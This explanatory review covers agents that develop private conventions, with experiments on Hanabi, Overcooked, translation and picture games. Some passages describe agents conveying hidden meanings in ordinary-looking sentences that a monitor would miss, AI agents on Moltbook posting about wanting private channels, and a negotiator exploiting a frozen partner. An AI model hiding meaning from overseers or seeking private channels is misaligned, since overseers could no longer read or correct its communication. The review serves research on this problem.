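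Testing with people is slow and expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces AH2AC2, a benchmark that uses bots in their place. The bots first learned to copy moves from over 147,000 games on a Hanabi website, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human style. Two of these bots together average 22.76 points in the two-player game. Unlike Hu and colleagues' test with people, the benchmark counts a game lost early as 0.

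Ordinary self-play agents averaged 10.16 with the human-like bots, and other-play agents averaged 13.91. The median for other-play was 19, so the partners understood each other fairly well in most games, but very low scores in some of the others pulled the average down. Off-belief learning, which is designed to keep agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves, averaged 21.04 without human data. The bots all learned from players who follow one family of conventions, called H-group, so these scores measure how well an agent plays with that community, not with people in general.

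More recent results separate agreement among runs from agreement with people even more sharply. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), compares several kinds of agent in two-player Hanabi:

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With human-like bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 |
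| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| Self-play guided by a language model's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 |

High-entropy self-play rewards agents for keeping their moves varied during training, which discourages them from committing early to one of several equivalent options. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that this can greatly raise cross-play scores without any special algorithm. In the table, it almost removes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar runs. However, these agents did slightly worse with the human-like bots than ordinary self-play agents. Every run had learned much the same conventions, which differed from those the bots had learned from people.

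The agents in the last row learned through self-play while also imitating a program that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote from a description of human conventions. Compared with high-entropy agents, they scored 0.2 points lower with copies of themselves and about 10 points higher with the human-like bots.

### Overcooked and unfamiliar situations

Hanabi players depend on hints, but agents can also form conventions about who goes where. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen they can both see in full. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points.

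Self-play agents did very well together and much worse with a program that imitated human players. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. If the human partner filled the bottom pot, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction. People had no such preference, so they and the agents kept colliding until the person gave way.

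The researchers then had 60 people play in five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. Some agents had trained with a model of human play, built from only part of the roughly 16 games recorded per kitchen. These agents outscored self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with simulated people, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

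Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the agents failed because human partners led them into situations they had never seen, which could happen even if nobody's conventions clashed. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that it explained much of the problem.

Agents trained together can play badly with strangers even in a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and it lights the even-numbered one for one animal and the odd-numbered one for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb, so the two don't need to agree on a convention. But if Bob trained with an Alice who always pressed the same button, he has never seen the other buttons' bulbs, and he fails with a new Alice who presses a different one.

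To test this in Overcooked, they paired separately trained agents, saved the situations that arose, and started later training games from there. Each agent still trained only with itself. In two of the five kitchens, ordinary agents had no trouble with strangers in the first place. In the other three, broader experience closed more than half of the total gap:

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself / with other runs | Broader experience: with itself / with other runs |
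|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

A low cross-play score does not prove that the agents' conventions clash. An agent that freezes because a plate is on the wrong counter is badly prepared, and it could freeze even with a partner that shares its conventions.

Gessler and colleagues therefore built a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which cooks have limited views and may have to learn the recipe from a partner's behaviour. Broader experience was not enough in this version. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 points with partners from their own training run and −55 with partners from other runs. Agents with broader experience averaged 156 and −17. Other-play raised the score with partners from other runs only to 4, and lowered the score with partners from the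 same run to 122.

### Language models as partners

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so separately developed models may share more conventions than agents that start from nothing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In its Hanabi games, one Grok 3 Mini agent played with one to four copies of a weaker model, o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, without the sharp drop in score typical of reinforcement-learning agents paired with strangers.

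Playing with human-like partners was harder. In AH2AC2's two-player game, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43 on average, or 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. Its median score was 0 in both cases. In the three-player game, it averaged over 14 and beat the other baseline methods. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it on only 100 games, a tenth as many as the other agents.

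Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used simpler games to find out where language models go wrong. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If the two have not agreed on what the light means, it is as likely to mislead Bob as to help him, so using it earns an average of 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

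In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, usually used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning. Gemini's reasoning included the point that neither meaning was inherently better, but it still chose a chance of 10 over a certain 5. Other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 did worse as Alice when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always turned the light on.

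Words gave the models more ways to coordinate, but also to disagree. Programs written by language models often matched options in alphabetical order, so that "cat", which comes before "dog", went with the first signal. The same rule would give the opposite match in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01, and another had a big red arrow on it. Either lever would have worked if both models had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the one that paid more, and Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

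Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short set of principles for avoiding any signal that an equivalent one could replace. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. The principles also made them too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played.

Newer models do much better on some of these problems. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write programs that would work with independently written partners, and let the models refine each program by having it play with itself. Each run began in a fresh session with differently worded instructions. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where ordinary self-play fell from 154 to −55, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 both with themselves and with programs from other runs. Programs by different companies' models also generally worked well together.

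Shared training data may explain part of this success, because two models trained on text about the same game might reproduce the same solution. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it, though. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six benchmark kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play, and the models also did well in two newly designed kitchens.

Language models can also follow a convention described to them. In Hanabi, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points when paired with a bot that uses the H-group conventions. With a written description of those conventions, they averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores when paired with itself.

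### Is this convention capture?

An obvious objection is that nothing has captured these agents. Their designers rewarded them for scoring well with their training partners, and they did.

A low cross-play score doesn't matter to designers who will only ever use the agents together, because it measures play with partners the agents will never meet. A pair of lever agents that never meets a stranger should choose one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and a pair of SAD agents that scores 23.97 with a private code has little room to improve.

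However, Hu et al. and Carroll et al. wanted agents that could work with new partners, including people. By that standard, 9.15 points with human players is a real loss. A better alternative was available in at least some cases. Agents guided by a language model's program played almost as well with their own copies and far better with human-like bots.

Chirra and colleagues' results suggest that how well agents play with strangers depends a lot on the goal their designers set. They kept each language model, its tools and its time limit the same, and changed only the goal and the way of choosing the final program. When the goal was the highest score in self-play, more capable models produced programs with a larger performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. When the goal was to work with independently written programs, more capable models produced programs that did better with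 strangers. In these experiments, private conventions resulted largely from a goal that left out strangers, the first of the three routes to convention capture.

It is less clear whether matching would keep such a convention in place after the designers corrected the goal. In the lever game it would, because an agent that switched to the odd lever alone would drop from 1 point to 0. In Hanabi, most of the remedies trained new agents from scratch, so they could not show whether existing agents would change. In the closest test, Yu and colleagues trained agents in ordinary self-play for 400 rounds, then replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones for another 100. Average cross-play scores rose with all three learning methods, but only to between 11.38 and 15.72 out of 25. The old codes may have resisted change, or 100 rounds may have been too few to learn new ones.

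## How does human language change when agents are rewarded only for understanding each other?

Hanabi agents build their private codes out of colours and numbers, but agents can also build them out of English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own hidden values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree on a split. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning. When both programs kept learning during practice, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore stopped updating one program after the imitation stage and trained only the other. They also returned the learning program to imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning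 updates.

Newspapers turned this into a story that Facebook had shut down its bots in alarm because they had invented a language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, writes that none of this was true. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a private language would not help with that. Mike Lewis gave the same reason at the time, in a remark The Independent repeated: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) also debunked the panic but blamed the gibberish on a software bug. The researchers' paper mentions no bug, only the effect of updating both agents.

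It is less clear how much the gibberish meant. Kahn reads one bot's line, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. That may be right, but Lewis and colleagues mention the divergence only in passing. They did not measure what the drifted messages conveyed, though later experiments did.

### When the listener learns too

In most of these experiments, a speaker sends a message, a listener acts on it, and the speaker earns a reward if the listener gets it right. If the listener also learns, it learns from the speaker's own messages, so the interpretations that determine the reward shift towards the speaker's usage.

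Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener whether a picture shows a child or a dog, and its reward is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct answer. At the start, the listener understands ordinary English. If the picture shows a child, the listener assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it hears "child" and 0.5 when it hears "punk", which doesn't help it choose between the two. If the listener never changes, the speaker earns 0.9 for saying "child" and 0.5 for saying "punk", so it soon stops using "punk".

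Now let the listener learn. If the two pictures are equally common, the best a listener can do on hearing a message *m* is to believe that the picture shows a child with probability

S(*m* | child) / [S(*m* | child) + S(*m* | dog)],

where S is how often the speaker uses that message for each picture. Say the speaker, still experimenting, uses "punk" for 20% of children and 1% of dogs, and "child" for the other 80% of children and, by mistake, 5% of dogs. A listener that has caught up with these habits gives the child a probability of 0.20/0.21, or 95%, on hearing "punk", and 0.80/0.85, or 94%, on hearing "child". The odd word now earns slightly more than the right one, so the speaker will use it more. Meanwhile, a person who hears "punk" is still guessing.

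Any set of words would work equally well here, as long as the speaker used different words for different pictures. English has an initial advantage because both agents start with it, but once the listener adapts, the reward gives them no reason to return to English if they drift from it.

Human languages drift too. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of this research, finds that human and agent languages change through the same basic process, in which speakers adapt to conventions they develop together. But people who speak a changing language change along with it, whereas someone who meets two trained agents had no part in forming their conventions.

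### The translation game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because nobody knows exactly what each message should have been. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) avoids this problem by using a translation game. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English one. Agent B reads only the English and translates it into German. The researchers had French, English and German versions of every sentence, so they could check A's English as well as B's German.

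The two agents first learned their languages separately, from translated talks. They then trained together on captions of photographs. For each caption *k*, Agent A received the reward

R = log p_B(De_k | En_k),

where En_k is the English that Agent A wrote, De_k is the correct German caption, and p_B is the probability that Agent B gives to that caption after reading the message. If Agent B gives the correct German a probability of 1%, the reward is about −4.6. At 10%, it is about −2.3. The correct English caption appears nowhere in the formula, and the agents never saw it during this stage. Agent B learned at the same time, by raising the probability of the correct German given whatever Agent A had written.

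The researchers also had to limit Agent A's messages to the number of words in the French sentence, because the agent had no incentive to stop writing and tended to repeat the same word.

They scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100 and counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. A fall in the score for Agent A's English means that it has moved away from what a person would have written. The figures for joint training are averages of three runs:

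| Training on the captions | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only Agent B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, language-model term | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both learn, both terms | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With no constraint, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. Most of the German improvement happened without drift. When Agent A could not change and only Agent B learned, the German score still rose by about 6 points, because Agent B was getting used to captions after training on talks. Letting Agent A change as well added only about 2 points in German and lowered the English score by nearly 15.

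For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it ran out of space. The message did not contain "man", but Agent B still wrote the German word *Mann*. In one run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". Agent A wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child". No training text had linked the two words, so the agents must have made the connection while they trained together.

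The drifted agent dropped common function words most often. When the human translation contained "to", the agent produced it only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for nouns. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words help less in distinguishing one sentence from another, so rewarding an agent only for conveying content does little to preserve them.

### Adding English and pictures to the reward

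Lee and colleagues then tried two additions to Agent A's reward. The first was a language model, trained on ordinary English text, that estimates how plausible a sentence is:

R = log p_B(De_k | En_k) + β_LM log p_LM(En_k).

p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to the message, and β_LM sets its weight. The results depended on the language model's training data. A model trained on Wikipedia raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63, and one trained on image captions, which were closer to the task, raised it to 25.05.

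A language model's score reflects only whether a sentence sounds like English. In the researchers' example, two agents could satisfy it by using "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The second addition, meant to prevent this, rewarded Agent A if a separate program, trained to match pictures with captions, could connect the message to the right photograph. On its own, this reward barely improved the English score, which reached only 14.20. Combined with the language model trained on captions, it brought the score to 26.24, close to where it had started. The researchers found no cases like "punk" when they used both.

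Agents trained with both terms wrote much better English, and their German improved too, reaching 27.86, more than 3 points above the unconstrained agents. So the drifted agents had not found the best way to do their job, even leaving aside what a human reader would want.

This is good evidence that the designers lost something and that an alternative was available. It is weaker evidence of convention capture, because two explanations fit. Agent B may have become so used to the strange English that Agent A could not improve by returning to ordinary English. Or Agent A may have been searching badly, since it had about 20,000 words to choose from at every step and only one reward at the end, and the extra terms may have guided the search. Lee and colleagues did not report feeding ordinary English to the drifted Agent B, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If Agent B's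 German got worse, Agent A would have had a reason to keep its odd habits.

### Three kinds of drift

The translation game shows how far messages move from a reference text, but not whether people can still use them. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested this with people. The speaker and the listener see the same two cartoon scenes, usually involving characters called Mike and Jenny. Only the speaker knows which scene is the target, and it sends a message to help the listener choose. Both are rewarded if the listener chooses correctly, which random guessing would achieve half the time.

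The researchers trained several kinds of speaker, each with a listener that learned alongside it. They then showed the messages to people, collecting 400 answers for each speaker. These are the results for pairs of similar scenes:

| How the speaker learned | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, by reward alone | 98% | 50% |
| From human captions alone | 77% | 78% |
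| From captions, then by reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original language | 79% | 69% |
| From captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |

The speaker trained from scratch did best with its own listener and no better than chance with people. This result shows how well two agents can understand each other without anyone else understanding them. It isn't a case of convention capture, because the speaker had never seen any English, only 100 meaningless symbols.

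The other speakers are more informative because they did learn English. The one trained on captions and reward together scored 17 percentage points higher than the caption-only speaker with its own listener, but 7 points lower with people. The researchers' stated aim was to teach agents to communicate with humans, and by that standard training with a partner made the speaker worse.

Lazaridou and colleagues identified three kinds of drift. One of them, structural drift, is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker, trained on captions and then by reward, described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Another wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent". An ordinary language model can detect this kind of drift because it assigns such sentences very low probability. The "camping" speaker may have simply learned badly rather than developed a private code, since it succeeded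 only 82% of the time with its own listener.

In semantic drift, the sentence is grammatical but doesn't fit the picture. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean "ground". To detect this, the researchers used a model to estimate how probable a sentence is as a description of a particular picture. They also counted how many words the sentence shared with human captions.

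Pragmatic drift is harder to find because the message is fluent and true, but the agents take it to mean something more or different than a person would. Checking the sentence alone will not reveal this, so the researchers compared how often the speaker's own listener and a human listener chose the right picture.

### "Mike has a hat"

To see whether pragmatic drift could occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues built a speaker that, for each target, chose one of the captions people had already written for that scene. Every message was therefore correct English and true of the picture. Training could change only which caption the speaker picked and how the agents processed the pictures.

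In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listener agent picked the right one. The two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something it does not mean in English. The researchers suggest it might have stood for "Mike has a yellow hat", or even for a difference in pixel brightness.

They then let training change more and more of the system:

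| What training could change | With its own listener | With people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −0.04 |
| Also the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% | +0.02 |
| Also the listener's vision network | 96% | 88% | +0.08 |

At first, people understood the speaker slightly better than its own listener did. By the end, the listener was 8 points ahead. The more freedom the agents had to adapt to each other, the more information they could convey in sentences that looked the same to everyone else.

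Two-thirds of this change came from the agents' listener getting better, and a third from people doing worse. The fall among people, from 92% to 88%, is the less certain part. If each figure is based on 400 answers, as in the main comparison, a difference of that size would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. The experiment shows clearly that agents can agree on extra meanings for ordinary sentences, but it is weaker evidence of how much this hurts human listeners, who still understood the speaker most of the time.

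Even a harmless-looking extra meaning could matter to designers who want to monitor what agents tell each other, because an auditor who read "Mike has a hat" would find nothing wrong with it.

### Listeners that stay the same

If drift happens because the listener changes during training, an obvious remedy is to freeze the listener, as Lewis and colleagues had done with their negotiators. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener to understand well-chosen human captions, then froze it and used it to reward new speakers. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a study of language models that learn by communicating, recommends the same approach, on the grounds that a fixed listener ties the speaker to the language the listener originally learned.

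They combined this with another remedy, reranking, which keeps the speaker's caption-writing network frozen. Ordinary reward training changes that network, so it can damage the speaker's English. A reranking speaker generates 20 possible captions for the target and learns only which one to send. One version learned a score for each caption. Another, the "noisy channel" version, multiplied two estimates: how likely a listener would be to pick the target after hearing the caption, and how natural the caption was as a description of the scene.

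| Speaker | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | The fixed listener itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, then reward, with language penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Captions and reward together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Reranking by learned score | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Reranking made the bigger difference. Even with a listener that learned, the noisy-channel speaker succeeded with people 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the better caption-only speaker. A program that could look up the human captions for both scenes and send the one that best told them apart scored only slightly higher, at 87%. Keeping the listener fixed helped three of the four speakers, though the noisy-channel speaker had little room to improve, and the fourth did slightly worse.

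Reranking works only if the frozen network produces at least one useful candidate. Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose suggestions might have little to do with the picture. Reranking also doesn't rule out semantic drift. The speaker that said the tent was in the tree used reranking, and it chose that sentence from its network's own suggestions.

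A fixed listener also has weaknesses that a speaker can learn to exploit. All four speakers did better with the fixed listener than with people, by as much as 12 points. The same happened with the Facebook negotiators. Training against a frozen partner kept their language close to human, but the trained negotiator outscored that partner 7.1 to 4.2 and lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. It reached a deal with its partner 90% of the time but with people only 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a program that had only imitated people. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their reward-trained programs tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The frozen partner often gave in to this, but people ended the negotiation without a deal.

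This problem differs from co-adaptation. The frozen partner would have behaved the same way with any other program, and designers can correct the problem by finding a better stand-in for people. When both agents learn, even a stand-in that imitated people perfectly at the start of training would not continue to do so.

Researchers have also tried to control drift with methods that repeatedly retrain agents on earlier or human language, such as seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play.

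### What happens in large language models?

All the agents in these experiments were small, even by the standards of their day. Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer of 256 units and learned most of their English from one collection of talks. Modern language models are trained on far more English, which might make their language harder to change, but they are also far more capable, so they might be better at inventing alternatives.

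The closest recent measurements concern models that train alone. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question. In the training it examines, the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning earns no reward, so the model has no direct incentive to keep it readable. Since the same network writes the reasoning and then uses it, each update can change both how it writes and how it reads, which resembles co-adaptation between agents.

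The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, five times each by reward and five times each by imitating worked solutions. To test how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. On a summary measure where a negative score means reward made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did, Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02. One Llama model, for example, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

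Sullivan and Koller think Qwen was different because it could already solve the problems. Before training, it gave the right answer about 61% of the time, counting both its first and last attempts, and much of what it had to learn was to stop writing after answering. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% and had to find new ways to solve the problems, which may have led them to write in new ways too. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems, and Qwen may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the task.

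They also gave each model's reasoning to models from its sister runs. With Llama and Gemma, models trained by reward understood one another less well than models trained by imitation. Separate runs seem to have drifted in different directions, much as separately trained Hanabi pairs settled on different codes. With Qwen, the result was the opposite.

The same paper offers a mathematical argument that designers cannot limit drift without also limiting reward. It defines the drift of a model π as

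LD(π) = E[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where P is how people would write both the reasoning and the answer to a question *x*, E is the average over questions, and D_KL is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution matches another. This definition makes the result weaker than it sounds. People sometimes give wrong answers, so P always leaves some probability for them. A model that wrote exactly like a person but became ever more certain of the right answer would drift without limit by this measure, although anyone could read its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that reasons as they do and still answers correctly must mean something different by the same words. They have not yet tested the claim about reward experimentally. In the translation game, at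 least, keeping the messages closer to English raised the score.

Language models can also form conventions without further training, by adapting to what their partner wrote earlier in the conversation. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), the two members of each pair took turns describing ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes so that the other could pick them out. Each pair went through the same ten figures five times.

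| Pair | Correct in the first round of figures | Correct in the last | Words per message, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly and were almost perfect by the fourth round, so they evidently learned something from each other. Their messages were long geometric descriptions, while people soon settled on short comparisons such as "the ice skater". When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write briefly and use comparisons, its messages to people became as short as those between people. Pairs of GPT-5 and a person became more accurate but still did worse than two people.

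The experiment did not test whether pragmatic drift explains the difference between 99% and 70%. The people in mixed pairs built a convention with GPT-5 from the beginning, rather than trying to understand messages that two copies of GPT-5 had developed together. They also wrote half of the descriptions themselves, so some of the failures were GPT-5 misunderstanding people. Other results also conflict. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a similar game in which pairs of AI models became less accurate as they went on, and a 2025 study in which models trained to be both understood and brief did form conventions with human listeners.

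Lazaridou and colleagues trained two small language models together by reinforcement learning, rewarding only mutual understanding, and then compared how well the partner and a person understood the messages. No published experiment appears to have done this with large language models, so nobody can say whether the 7-point loss with human listeners in 2020 would be larger or smaller today. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), research on emergent languages typically trains relatively small agents together, while research on communication between language models starts from large models that already have a language and tries to preserve their abilities.

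Most language models that talk to each other in public cannot drift in this way. In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels, and some news reports took this as a sign that machines were plotting to escape human control. Kahn points out that the models behind those agents had finished training, so nothing they wrote to each other changed their networks. The agents were probably imitating science fiction, online forums and perhaps news coverage of the Facebook experiment. But Kahn reports that some researchers want to build agents that keep learning by reinforcement as they interact with the world. If two such agents worked together, each one's reward could again depend on whether the other understood it.

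## Does success at the task show that a convention is sound?

Two agents can succeed with a code almost every time even if the code relies on something their designers never intended. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) reports this result in a guessing game with photographs. A sender and a receiver saw the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender knew which was the target, and it sent one of 100 symbols to help the receiver choose. Both earned a reward of 1 if the receiver chose correctly. The researchers who introduced the game a year earlier hoped that the symbols would come to stand for kinds of object, as words do.

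### Communicating about noise

A network that could already recognise objects turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers, in which similar objects had similar numbers. Each agent converted this list into its own internal representation. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's representations, the receiver's representations and the original lists, then correlated these three sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order of similarity in both sets being compared.

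In the 96 runs out of 100 where the agents learned to communicate, the sender's and receiver's representations correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the original numbers. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original numbers but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. Pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the original numbers but about 0.95 for both agents. In the four runs where communication failed, the agents' representations correlated less with each other (0.39) but more with the original numbers (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

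The researchers then replaced the pictures with random noise. The agents had trained only on photographs, but they still picked the right input 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another version of the game, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so that the details of a particular picture would help less. Agents trained this way succeeded with noise 87% of the time.

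Success with noise can be legitimate, since two people could also tell two patches of static apart by calling one "the darker one". But a word like "beaver" wouldn't help them, so the agents were probably using their symbols for some low-level feature of the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni think each symbol expressed a comparison between the two inputs, because the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of noise pairs when the other input became the target. But a code with a separate name for each input would usually change symbols too, which weakens that evidence. Either kind of code is fine if the designers only want the agents to pick the right picture, but useless if they want symbols that people could learn as words.

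Researchers have since used the noise test to check other codes. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) applied it to a harder game, where the receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures and had a 0.8% chance of guessing correctly. In some runs, they trained both agents on identical copies of the target. In others, they cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures at random, so the two agents saw different versions.

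| Pictures during training | Vision network | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

A designer who chose agents by their success with real pictures would have picked the ones that could also communicate about noise. Testing them on new kinds of object would have made this mistake more likely, because those agents' lead was even larger there. Yet the most successful pair's symbols had no detectable connection with the kinds of object in the pictures, while both pairs trained on altered pictures showed a clear connection. So an alternative closer to what the researchers wanted was available, but it earned less reward. This is a loss caused by an incomplete reward, but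 it is not yet evidence of convention capture, because the researchers trained new agents with altered pictures and did not test whether the old ones would have kept their code.

Dessì and colleagues add that passing the noise test does not prove that symbols have meanings people would recognise, so they also compared the symbols with human labels for the pictures.

Other common measures, such as topographic similarity, can mislead in the same way as task success. Topographic similarity is high when similar things get similar messages, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes it as widely used. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) repeated the picture game with a newer vision network and again found that the agents' representations moved towards each other and away from the pictures. Topographic similarity was higher in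 runs where the agents' representations agreed more (correlation 0.84). A language that looks well structured may therefore partly reflect two agents adapting to each other.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also penalised agents whose representations moved away from the pictures or from each other. This stopped the drift without reducing success, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. The penalty also didn't make them better at telling apart pictures such as a tree that had smashed into a car and a car that had smashed into a tree.

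### Successful misunderstandings

In the picture games, one agent always sent and the other always received. If agents take turns, they can succeed every time while using the same signal in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using a game in which the sender sees which of two states the environment is in and sends a signal. The receiver gets the signal but can't see the state, and chooses one of two actions. Each state has one right action, and both agents get 1 if the receiver takes it and −1 if not. The sender never sees what the receiver did, and neither agent knows in advance which action is right for which state. The researchers meant the game as an extreme model of partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

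Suppose that action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 is right in state 2. Agents A and B could settle on this code, using the signals *c* and *d*:

| Sender | State | Signal | Receiver's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | *c* | B takes action 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | *d* | B takes action 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | *d* | A takes action 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | *c* | A takes action 2 | 1 |

Every round succeeds, but B responds to *c* with action 1 and A responds to it with action 2. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, because each sender would have responded differently to its own signal. It can last because the agents keep separate records of what worked when they sent a signal and what worked when they received it, and the reward does not make the two records match.

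Although the pair has one code for each direction, an agent would misunderstand its partner if it assumed that they both used signals the same way. When A sends *c* in state 1 and gets a reward, it would wrongly infer that B took action 2, as A would have done on receiving *c*, and that action 2 is right in state 1.

A third agent exposes the mismatch. Agent C should take action 1 when it hears *c* from A, but action 2 when it hears *c* from B. The agents in this experiment did not keep separate records for different partners, so whichever action C learned would be wrong with either A or B.

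The researchers ran each of three experiments 1,000 times. Agents played 10,000 rounds, then 10,000 more after a change in who could play with whom. The third column below shows how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal.

| Agents at the start | Reward before the change | Sender would have done the same | Change | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
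| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all playing with each other | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, but two never play together | 0.99 | 50% | All play with each other | 0.71 |

The 49% for two agents is an average of two very different outcomes. In about 40% of runs, the sender would almost always have done the same as the receiver, and in another 40% it almost never would have. Agents in the first group of runs adapted to the newcomer, while agents that had settled on opposite uses did not. Because a failed round subtracts 1 point, an average reward of 0.80 means that 90% of rounds succeeded.

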